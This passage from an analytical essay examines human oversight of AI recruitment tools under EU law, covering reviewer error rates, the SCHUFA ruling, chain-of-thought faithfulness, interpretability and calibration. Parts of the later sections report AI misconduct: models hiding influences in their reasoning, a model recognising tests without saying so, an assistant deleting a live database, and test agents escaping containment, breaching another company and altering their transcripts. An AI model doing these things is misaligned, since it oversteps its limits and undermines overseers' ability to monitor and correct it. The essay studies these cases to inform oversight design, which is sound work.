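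Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use signal detection theory to separate two things that affect how many errors people report. Sensitivity is how well they can tell errors from correct outputs. Response bias is how readily they report an error on given evidence. In the standard version of the theory, the evidence for correct and faulty outputs follows two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and sensitivity is the distance between their centres:

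d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. The recruiters in the first example have a sensitivity of 0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.9, and those in the second about 1.4. The second group have therefore become worse at telling good summaries from bad ones, not just more reluctant to object.

An employer could tell the first group of recruiters to be more suspicious, which would change their response bias but not their sensitivity. To reach a hit rate of 90% this way, they would have to accept a false alarm rate of about 27% and challenge roughly 2,600 correct summaries. Raising sensitivity avoids this trade-off. More time per file, training, or links from each statement to its source might raise it, and a provider can test whether its interface does.

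All these calculations work only if someone can sort the outputs into correct and faulty ones. Langer and colleagues argue that the model also works for unfair outputs, but only after someone has chosen a standard of fairness. If a recruiter and an employer use different standards, the recruiter may count as a hit what the employer counts as a false alarm.

### "Meaningful" intervention under data protection law

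Before the AI Act, EU law already had to distinguish real human involvement from a formality. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

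Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to add a nominal reviewer. European data protection authorities tried to close this loophole in 2017 guidance. As Laux reports, the guidance requires oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The AI Act gives organisations less reason to do this because, as the European Commission reads it, having a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category.

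The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a related loophole in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only provided information and that its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case saw a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not explain it because it did not have the information.

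The Court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An insufficient score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases", according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, and treating the score as mere preparation would have risked circumventing Article 22. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a law firm's commentary, adds that the Court read the article as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the individual does not invoke it. TLT's *Schufa case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*, also a law firm's commentary, notes that it remained unclear whether SCHUFA could rely on an exception.

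The ruling could matter for recruitment tools. If a company scores applicants as a service and employers almost never interview anyone with a low score, the scoring may itself count as the decision under the GDPR, even if recruiters have the formal power to overrule it. The ruling is less clearly relevant to a company that only sells software and never processes applicants' data, because SCHUFA calculated the scores itself.

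The EDPS takes a similar approach in its paper, though it expressly offers no legal interpretation. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it wants deployers to presume that the process is automated and to apply effective oversight. It also distinguishes "meaningful" from "effective" oversight, terms that Sterz and colleagues treat as synonyms. Oversight is meaningful if a person is actively involved and in a position to improve decisions, and effective if their involvement has a tangible positive effect on outcomes, particularly by preventing or reducing harm. By these definitions, a conscientious recruiter with full authority who still misses most errors might provide meaningful oversight that is not very effective.

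How often people follow a system's recommendations is a reasonable test of its influence, which was the question in SCHUFA, but a poor test of oversight. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS rightly observes that this figure may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about independent judgement. The recruiters in the second illustrative example also accept about 95% of outputs, but they miss 60 errors out of 100, while perfect overseers would accept 99% of outputs.

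A better test checks whether overseers catch errors that the testers already know about. The EDPS recommends Threat Image Projection as a model. During real security screening, software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells operators whether they caught them. This keeps operators alert and measures the share of inserted threats they catch. It is safer in live use than planting false insulin doses, which AESIA confines to test environments, because operators learn at once that the threat was fictional.

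### Institutions that expect overseers to fail

Laux assumes that some overseers will be incompetent, tired, biased or under the wrong incentives, and that training will not fully solve this. Democracies face the same problem with officials and respond with elections, courts and the separation of powers. Laux calls this approach institutionalised distrust and argues that it can make oversight trustworthy.

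The proposal distinguishes two roles. First-degree overseers can influence the initial decision, as a recruiter does when reviewing a shortlist. Second-degree overseers, such as auditors and appeal bodies, can only correct a decision afterwards. Laux then sets out six principles, mainly for public institutions:

- justification of the system and its oversight, with evidence that the overseers can do their job;
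- periodical mandates, so that auditors rotate and do not become dependent on the companies they audit;
- collective decisions;
- limited competence, in the sense of limited powers, for each oversight institution;
- justiciability and accountability, so that people can appeal or go to court; and
- transparency about how oversight works and how well it performs.

The benefit of adding reviewers depends on how their judgements are combined. Article 14(5) requires two people to confirm a biometric match, and Laux objects that two are almost always too few to improve a judgement by combining opinions. That may be too harsh. If each person has the 60% hit rate and 5% false alarm rate of the first example, and either can block an output, together they catch 84% of errors, though their joint false alarm rate rises to nearly 10%. Three people deciding by majority catch only 65% of errors, but their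 false alarm rate falls below 1%, and almost three-quarters of their objections are justified.

These gains require the reviewers to make independent mistakes, which is unlikely if they all read the same misleading summary. Laux warns that groups can amplify their members' errors instead of correcting them. The EDPS suggests having two people assess a case in parallel, without knowing each other's decision, so that neither influences the other. This removes one source of shared error, but the same summary can still mislead both reviewers. It also takes twice the work of a single review, or three times with a third reviewer.

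The other principles have drawbacks too. Rotating auditors makes them harder to capture, but each new auditor has to learn the system, so Laux suggests combining some rotation with a minimum standard of competence. Limiting the powers of a competent body may shift decisions to a less competent one. Evidence of performance is easier to demand for safety than for fundamental rights, because people agree that injuries are bad but disagree about what makes a ranking fair. Laux expects the principles to improve incentives more reliably than competence, which is a serious limitation if the overseer's main problem is that errors are hard to see.

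The EDPS cites research suggesting that safeguards based on distrust may also fail if an organisation's implicit norms are biased. For example, a second recruiter with the same manager and targets as the first may approve the first one's mistakes.

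## Why is it hard to specify what the overseer of a generative model should look for?

A hit rate means something only if somebody can say which outputs are faulty. Article 14 leaves that to the provider, who has to work it out before the first sale. One argument holds that the provider of a generative model cannot do so:

1. To design oversight, the provider has to say what normal operation and an anomaly look like.
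2. Self-supervised training teaches a model to predict data. It does not define an error for any particular task.
3. Generative models are nonlinear, so good behaviour on tested inputs does not guarantee good behaviour on similar ones.
4. Their outputs are open-ended, so they make kinds of errors that nobody listed.
5. The provider therefore cannot fully state before the sale what the overseer must detect.

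This argument applies strongly to a general assistant but only weakly to a tool that copies facts from a job application into a form. For a tool that writes an assessment of each applicant, the argument's strength is somewhere in between and depends largely on how the provider designs the tool.

### Does the overseer need a list of errors?

Article 14 requires overseers to be able to detect anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance, which seems to require some idea of what performance to expect. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) turns the Act's technical requirements into 488 questions for providers of recruitment tools, developed with help from staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. One is which outputs or patterns the provider treats as signs of a risk. A provider with no answer can tell overseers little about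 what to look for, either in the instructions or in training.

The law's phrase "unexpected performance" suggests that overseers should notice problems nobody predicted, and people can often do this without a list of possible errors. A recruiter who compares a summary with the CV will spot an invented degree even if the instructions never mention invented degrees. The recruiter needs a rule for making the comparison, such as "every statement in the summary must have support in the application", which covers many kinds of error without naming each one.

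The first premise is therefore true only in a weaker form. The provider has to give the overseer a criterion for what to look for, but not a list of every case. Article 9 supports this because it requires testing against metrics set in advance, which a provider cannot do without deciding what to count.

### What training treats as an error

Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*, a white paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, contrast self-supervised training with supervised learning, in which developers attach the right answer to each example, so the labels define what an error is. In self-supervised training, a language model typically incurs this penalty for each token:

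penalty = −ln(probability that the model gave to the actual next token)

The penalty is 0.51 if the model gave the actual next word a probability of 60%, and 2.30 if it gave it 10%. The formula includes nothing about hiring. When the finished model writes "She holds a nursing licence" about a new applicant, there is no actual next word to compare its output with, and the sentence may be very probable just because most nurses' CVs contain something like it.

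The second premise is therefore true of the first stage of training. Later tuning does define errors, but mostly general ones. A rater who marks down rude or evasive answers is not deciding whether a summary for a particular vacancy should mention a gap in employment.

A recruitment provider can supply the definition of error that the model's original training lacked. It could pay recruiters to mark the faults in several thousand summaries, then use the results to tune the model or only to test it. Mock and colleagues point out that even an application that developers build purely by writing prompts usually needs labelled data for testing. The definition can come from that test set, but somebody still has to write it.

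Defining an error is hard partly because hiring is a matter of judgement. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three language models stood in for recruiters who disagree. They judged the same résumés and reached different final verdicts on 39% of them. A conventional classifier hides this problem more than it solves it. If its provider uses past hiring decisions as labels, an "error" is any departure from those decisions, even prejudiced ones.

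### Similar inputs, different results

No input has a fixed effect in a neural network, so the provider has to test the system, and the tests cover only the inputs somebody tried.

In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) measured how much a résumé's presentation affects the score a language model gives it. They invented 102 candidates in 17 occupations and wrote five versions of each résumé with the same qualifications, including a wordier one and one with the smoother prose of an AI rewrite. Six small open models scored every version separately. Rewriting the résumés changed which of two candidates scored higher in 28% to 46% of comparisons, depending on the model. The most accurate model scored the stronger candidate higher 78% of the time, but rewriting still changed its result in 30% of comparisons.

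A changed decision can correct a mistake as well as introduce one, and the measure also counts a move from a tie to a slight preference. In about a fifth of the pairs, the candidates were equally qualified, so a change matters less. Simple keyword matching changed only 4% to 5% of decisions, but the task was easy for it because the rewritten résumés kept many of the key phrases.

Larger models have a related problem. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, and several open ones. In simple tests with an instruction not to discriminate, the models showed little racial or gender bias. When the tests included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the models favoured Black and female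 candidates, with differences in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points. A provider that had run only the simple tests would have told employers there was no such bias to look for.

A provider also cannot safely assume which group will lose out. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) audited 14 models and found that the direction of racial bias reversed between model generations. Other findings also conflict. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) cites one experiment in which language models favoured White over Hispanic applicants and acceptance rates varied across 820 prompt templates, and another in which a GPT model gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones. An alert should therefore trigger on a gap in either direction.

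Researchers disagree about how sensitive models are to the wording of prompts. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of up to 76 percentage points in accuracy between prompts that differed only in format. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring, because rigid rules mark a right answer as wrong if its form is unexpected. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 under rigid scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across twelve prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the answers, the standard deviation was half a point.

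*JudgeSense* (2026) replies that the judging model may itself be sensitive to wording, and that researchers have to measure this sensitivity. But Hua and colleagues also had people check a sample of the answers, and only 73% of questions got the same verdict under all twelve wordings. This result is more useful for oversight because an overseer deals with individual applicants, and individual answers can change while the average stays almost constant.

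A provider can avoid some of this by using the same prompt every time, as a recruitment tool normally would. The provider cannot control how applicants write, so the résumé experiment is probably a better guide to the remaining risk than experiments on prompts.

### The same input twice

A generative model can produce different outputs from identical inputs, even when developers turn off random sampling by setting the "temperature" to zero. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that GPT-4o mini still produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs at that setting, and in almost every run at a temperature of 0.7. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), a study of clinical notes, attributes the variation at zero partly to rounding differences when many calculations run in parallel. One changed token early in a long text can then alter everything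 after it.

*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that a model's runs can differ in wording as long as they agree on the properties that the surrounding process depends on. By this standard, some results are quite good. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 did a narrow programming task in three runs and succeeded about 96% of the time in each. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had nine models score the same applications four times. Every model's scores had an average standard deviation of half a point or less on a ten-point scale, though half a point could still decide whether a borderline applicant gets an interview.

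Generative models appear less reliable on longer tasks that give them more freedom. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents based on 15 models from early 2024 to mid-2026 five times on each task. All the agents had low consistency, so an agent that could solve a task often failed it on another run. The newest models handled reworded instructions only modestly better than older ones.

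Stable results can also be falsely reassuring. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models selected genes from the same data under two similar prompts. Repeating either prompt gave nearly the same list each time, but the lists differed between prompts. A provider that only repeated one prompt would have missed this difference, though some of it may have been legitimate because the prompts had slightly different emphases.

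All this supports the third premise as a warning about testing, although run-to-run variation comes from sampling and computation, not from nonlinearity. But the premise applies equally to classifiers built from neural networks, which are also nonlinear, and the Act clearly provides for human oversight of those. In several of the hiring experiments above, the language models were themselves used as classifiers, giving each application a number.

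### A score and a written assessment

Suppose an employer can choose between two products. One is a classifier that gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100. Its provider trained it on records of which past employees completed their probation. The other is a language model that writes a half-page assessment of each applicant.

| | Classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A score that is too high or too low, given who later completes probation | An invented licence, a missing job, true sentences with an unfair emphasis, and so on |
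| Threshold | A score, such as 70, above which the employer invites the applicant | None, until the provider chooses something to count |
| Alert | The score is close to 70, a field is empty, or one group's invitation rate falls too far behind | A separate checker finds, for example, a statement with no support in the application |

The classifier's provider can try every threshold on past cases. Among 1,000 test applicants, a threshold of 70 might wrongly exclude 90 people and wrongly include 40, while a threshold of 60 might exclude 50 and include 110. The provider can choose between them and tell recruiters to look hardest at scores near the line. It can also set an alert for unequal treatment. If the employer invites 20% of men and 12% of women, the gap is eight points, and a limit of five would trigger a review. (The numbers are less solid in live use, because an employer never finds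 out whether the people it rejected would have completed their probation.)

The written assessment has no natural equivalent of 70. The provider could use the probability the model assigned to its own words, but that measures how predictable a phrase was, and the false sentence about a nursing licence may be very predictable. Counting unsupported statements is more promising, but it requires a way to find them, which is often a second language model. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) found that incidental cues in the prompt could change such automated judges' verdicts on software code, so the provider has to test the checker as well. Comparing men and women is also harder, because somebody must first turn the assessments into numbers.

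The usual ways of organising oversight fit classifiers better than generative models. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that having a person approve each decision, monitor for exceptions or review overall performance assumes a classifier whose output a person receives. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, make a similar point about automation research, whose classic findings come from trained operators in bounded domains. This limitation matters less for recruitment than for a public chatbot, because a recruiter can get training and the domain has some bounds.

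### Errors that nobody listed

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^1,500 possible texts of 300 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but the rest still far outnumber the classifier's 101 possible scores, and a wrong score can only be too high or too low.

A provider can still cover every text with a few broad headings, such as invention, omission and unfairness, but headings that broad give a recruiter little help. An instruction to "look for unfairness", for example, is nearly useless. More specific instructions help more but leave gaps, some of them surprising.

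Pagan and colleagues found that the model used to write a cover letter can affect how other models score it. They had eleven models write cover letters for the same 500 candidates and nine of those models score the letters. When the screening models saw only the letter, those written by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above the average on a ten-point scale, and those by a small Llama model that applicants can run on a laptop scored 0.53 below it. Some screeners also gave higher scores to letters they had written themselves. The largest advantage shrank to 0.12 when the screeners also had the CV. Even then, in the worst combination, about two of 25 well-qualified candidates lost their place to weaker ones because of the model that had written their letters.

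A recruiter reading one file at a time could not see this, and few providers would have thought to warn about it a few years ago. Providers can test for the effect now that researchers have described it, but the list they had before was incomplete. The screeners in this experiment produced only scores, so the unexpected error came from the free-text input, not from an open-ended output. The fourth premise therefore overstates the role of outputs. A language model that reads anything an applicant writes can respond to features nobody considered, even if it returns only a number.

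Unplanned abilities cause the same difficulty. Mock and colleagues note that large language models could translate on request, although nobody had set out to train them to translate. The ability to infer applicants' demographics matters more for hiring. When Karvonen and Marks removed direct demographic information from résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network, the models' decisions differed between historically Black colleges and mainly White ones. College names also signal other things, such as prestige, but removing the models' internal representation of race greatly reduced the difference. An employer that deletes applicants' names therefore still needs its overseers to look for racial bias.

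Well-known accidents are weaker evidence than they first appear that a generative model's errors are hard to foresee. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a live database, and a New York City chatbot that advised businesses to break the law. Both failures came to light in use, but the coding assistant had instructions not to do what it did, and wrong advice is an obvious risk for an advice service. These cases show that a provider can foresee a kind of error and still fail to prevent it.

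### A model without a purpose and a system with one

There is also a legal objection to this argument. The Act's requirements apply to a system with an intended purpose, and Article 14 requires oversight measures in proportion to the risk, so a provider does not have to describe everything a language model might do wrong. A recruiter, for example, has to detect only problems that could unfairly deny someone an interview, which is a much shorter list than one that includes clumsy sentences.

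Mock and colleagues support this objection. They consider it impossible in principle to show that a general model is trustworthy, because it performs an open-ended number of tasks in unlimited domains. They think a provider can show this for a particular use, once it has defined the task and the permitted inputs. Engineers of self-driving cars call the permitted inputs an operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the system should work. A recruitment provider could limit its tool to job applications in four languages, under ten pages long and with readable text. Any other input would count as an anomaly by definition and go to a person.

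Such limits were hard to draw even before generative models. Mock and colleagues note that the provider of a pedestrian detector has to decide whether it must recognise a person at the edge of the picture with only one hand visible. They also ask how to judge whether a summary is correct. Describing the permitted inputs does not answer that question, and it still needs an answer under the proportionality rule, because a false or slanted summary is a serious risk in hiring.

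The objection is weakest for general assistants. Under the European Commission's draft reading of intended purpose, which the law firm Hogan Lovells calls "a very significant expansion" of the high-risk rules, these assistants could have a purpose in the legal sense, but it would be too broad for providers to work out from it what overseers should look for. Providers would have to describe oversight for recruitment, credit and every other high-risk use they had left open, or properly exclude those uses.

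### Narrowing the task

A provider can supply a good part of the missing specification by giving the model a narrower task. Suppose the recruitment tool returns "met", "not met" or "unclear" for each essential requirement in the job advertisement, instead of an assessment. For each "met", it also returns a quotation from the application, and ordinary software checks that the quotation occurs there.

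Most errors now have a definite form. If the model invents a quotation, the software rejects it. If the quotation is real but does not prove the point, such as "assisted the licensed nurse" as evidence of a licence, the recruiter can see the problem on the screen. If the model returns "not met" although the licence is on page four, the recruiter can find the error only by searching the application, so the instructions should require recruiters to check every "not met" before rejecting anyone. The provider can count each kind of error in tests and set a limit for it.

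Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026), in *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, apply a similar idea to medication instructions that a language model writes for patients. Their system compares the text with structured data on the dose, the timing and how to take the drug. If the text contradicts the data, lacks a necessary warning or scores poorly for readability, the system sends it to a person before the patient sees it. They treat these automatic checks as signals of risk, not final judgements, which seems wise because they have not yet tested the design with users. The approach also depends on reliable structured data, such as a hospital's prescription, and there is no equivalent record of how promising a job applicant is.

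Other evidence favours smaller tasks. In the experiments by Rabanser and colleagues, reliability improved moderately over two years on structured customer-service tasks and hardly at all on open-ended ones, though the two sets of tasks differed in other ways. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that random variation affects models with shorter answers less, because fewer tokens are exposed to it. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) reports that more precise prompts, with domain-specific terms and explicit instructions, reduced the variance in performance on programming tasks by up to 40.7%. Karvonen and Marks had more success reducing bias by changing the model's internal calculations than by changing its instructions. Their method kept differences in interview rates below 2.5% in all their tests, but a provider can use it only with access to those calculations.

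An answer in a fixed format, such as "Nursing licence: met", is easier to check than a paragraph about the licence but can be just as false. Links to source documents help a recruiter catch invented statements more than omissions, because the recruiter can follow a link from a statement to its source but has to read the whole application to find what is missing. Adding a single free-text field for "overall impression" would bring back most of the original difficulty.

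### What remains impossible to specify

A provider cannot fully state what overseers of a generative model must detect, but the same is true of a neural-network classifier and arguably of any complicated machine. Article 14 requires effective oversight, not a full statement of what to detect. For errors that recruiters can check against a document, a provider can supply a criterion, a limit and a reasonable set of examples.

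The argument holds for judgements that no document can settle. Two assessments can contain only true sentences, yet one may emphasise a career break and the other a promotion. The provider can give recruiters examples of unfair emphasis, but not a test that two careful recruiters would always apply the same way.

That difficulty also exists when a person writes the assessment, but an employer can ask a colleague what they meant and learn their habits over time. A provider that cannot offer a workable substitute could sell a tool that only finds and quotes the evidence, and leave the judgement to the recruiter. Many customers would find that less attractive, since they probably wanted a language model to write a judgement on each of 400 applicants.

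## Can an overseer find out why a model gave a particular output?

A recruiter who thinks an assessment is slanted can ask the language model why it stressed the career break, but its answer may not give the real reason. The reasoning a model writes out, analysis of its internal activity, and estimates of its confidence might tell the recruiter more, but none of these can yet reliably explain a single output. Whether this is a legal problem for the provider depends on what Article 14 means by enabling overseers to "correctly interpret" output.

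### The reasoning a model writes out

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. This reasoning can help produce the answer because each result the model writes down becomes input for the next step. But it need not include everything that affects the answer. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects the factors that determined the answer.

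*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit a factor that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite one that did not. In its example, a model compares two candidates for a nursing job, a compassionate 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman with good problem-solving skills, and favours the woman by 74% to 26%. If her age affected the result and the explanation mentions only her skills, the explanation is incomplete. If her skills made no difference, the explanation is also unsound.

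The usual way to test whether a model's stated reasoning is incomplete is to plant a hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. For the five hints that consisted of added text, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. A judging model found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. The rate was 79.4% when the hint was presented as coming from a stolen answer key, 53.9% when it was attributed to a Stanford professor and 35.5% when it was a statement that the model had chosen that answer before. The last two hints are closer to what a recruitment tool might encounter, such as a manager's comment or an earlier rating left in the file.

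These figures are rough. A second way of classifying the same cases gave 82.6%. For the model DeepSeek-R1, Young found a rate of 74.8%, while an earlier experiment with less explicit hints had found 39%. Young also ran each question only once per condition, so some of the switches may have happened by chance. If a hint had no effect, leaving it out of the reasoning is not a fault.

The final answer reveals much less than the reasoning does. In a keyword search, Young found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but only 28.6% of the answers. For one open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that the reasoning mentioned the hint and the answer omitted it in 55.4% of 10,506 cases, while the reverse happened in 0.5%. A provider that shows recruiters only the model's final answer is therefore hiding the more informative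 text. But the full reasoning would take recruiters a long time to read. At 1,500 words per applicant, which is within the range Young measured, 400 applications would produce 600,000 words.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that hint tests confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning, since any short text has to leave something out. They took reasoning that had failed the hint test and replaced it with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the reasoning had affected the answers even though it never mentioned the hint. When they sampled one model 16 times per question, the chance that at least one passage mentioned the professor reached almost 90%. For hints hidden in metadata or formatting, taking more samples hardly raised the chance of a mention.

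This is a good defence of studying written reasoning, but it is less reassuring for a recruiter, who reads one explanation per applicant. If that explanation omits the applicant's age, it doesn't help much that another of the 16 would have included it.

### Explanations as predictions

The best evidence in favour of models' explanations comes from a different kind of test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They had 18 models make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether an employee would soon leave a company, and explain them. Five other models then predicted the first model's answer for a slightly different employee, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

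gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the rise in accuracy divided by the original error rate, so a rise from 80% to 85% is a gain of 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or 25%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, every model's explanations improved accuracy, with gains between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models, including stronger ones, which suggests that a model has some information about itself that an outside observer lacks.

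However, 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five observers predicted wrongly. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. Such cases do not seem to mainly reflect hidden bias. When the models predicted incomes, a change in education made a misleading explanation about 40% more likely, while a change in sex, race or age made no difference. The observers were also models, so the gain for human overseers may be larger or smaller.

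Even when a model's reasoning is informative overall, a reader may not be able to tell which parts mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) had small models continue their solutions to mathematical problems 50 times from each step, to measure how much the step changed the chance of reaching the same final answer. In one solution, two sentences raised nearly the same doubt about a possible error, but the first left that chance unchanged and the second raised it from about 52% to 94%. Models that judged the steps from their text alone were only partly able to identify the important ones.

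*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes a failure that matters more for document-summarising tools. In one set of tests, a Claude model argued in 65% of its reasoning passages that the source was misinformation before producing an output that departed from it. The reasoning looked responsible, but the user had asked for an output faithful to the source. A recruiter would find such a departure faster by checking the job application than by reading the model's reasoning.

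Unfaithful reasoning also doesn't reliably indicate a wrong answer. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent association between unfaithfulness and wrong answers across models and datasets, and *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) warns that accuracy and consistency are misleading signs of faithfulness in clinical questions. A recruiter who rejected every recommendation with a doubtful explanation would therefore discard many good ones and still miss some errors.

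Written reasoning may also become less useful for oversight. *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's 2025 evaluation, monitors that read the reasoning detected misbehaviour much better than monitors that saw only the model's actions. But a later OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), measured how well models solve problems without writing anything down and how far they can control what their reasoning contains. Several ordinary ways of improving models increase one or the other ability. Both measures are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but together they indicate that more capable models will be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning.

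### Analysis of internal activity

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a list of numbers, often thousands, called activations. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that correspond to something a person can name. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to tell apart activations from texts that involve a concept, such as an applicant's race, and activations from texts that do not.

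A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not be using it. To find out, researchers remove or strengthen the pattern the probe found and see whether the output changes. Karvonen and Marks did this with race in their hiring experiments. A change in the output is better evidence of a cause than anything the model writes about itself.

Newer tools translate activations into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a model together. One turns a set of activations into a description, the other tries to rebuild the activations from that description, and both are rewarded for accurate reconstruction. The descriptions can include traits that the text only implies, such as a user's gender or occupation, so in a recruitment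 tool they could help the provider decide where to test for bias. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model's activations indicated that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. The training doesn't reward descriptions for being true, however, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

Interpretability researchers have scaled back their efforts to explain models completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems (Smith, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. It used to seek a full account of how neural networks work, but now favours research likely to help safety within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities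 update*). One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already runs monitors based on models' internal activity, but the team does not consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

Simpler methods also remain competitive. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, says that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits "poorly understood".

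Expert investigators often have to do without these tools too. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that the outside investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board, and that their 91-page report never mentions activations. The agents had altered small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated.

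A recruiter is unlikely to get more than those investigators had. The provider can make better use of internal analysis if it has access to the activations. Before the sale, it can find out which features of a job application influence the result and warn employers about them.

### Confidence estimates

A recruiter may not need to know why a model gave an answer if the tool can say how likely the answer is to be right. Such estimates are calibrated if they match the actual results, so that about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are correct. Suppose a tool decides whether each of 1,000 applicants has a required licence and states its confidence each time:

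| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 600 | 570 | 30 |
| 70% | 400 | 280 | 120 |

This tool's estimates are useful because they are calibrated and also help separate right answers from wrong ones. A recruiter who rechecks only the 400 less certain answers covers 120 of the 150 errors. If the tool had stated 95% for every applicant, it would have been overconfident by ten points, since only 85% of its answers are right. Stating 85% for every applicant would have been perfectly calibrated, but it would not have helped the recruiter decide which files to open.

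*The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI* (Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova, 2024) reports that large language models often have similarly high confidence in correct and incorrect answers. The paper describes two general remedies. A developer can train several models, typically five, and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty, or run one model 10 to 50 times with random parts of the network switched off and measure how much the results vary.

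Both are easier to apply to a class label than to free text. "Licence" or "no licence" is a single claim that is either true or false. A half-page assessment may contain twenty claims, and if each has an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are is only 67%. The recruiter can't tell from that figure which claim to check. Different runs may also express the same fact in different words, so software has to determine whether "registered nurse" and "holds a nursing licence" mean the same thing before it can count them. If the model misreads a badly scanned page the same way every time, all the runs will match and the mistake will look like certainty. Neither method can assign a number to an omitted job or an unfair emphasis, because these are not claims in the text.

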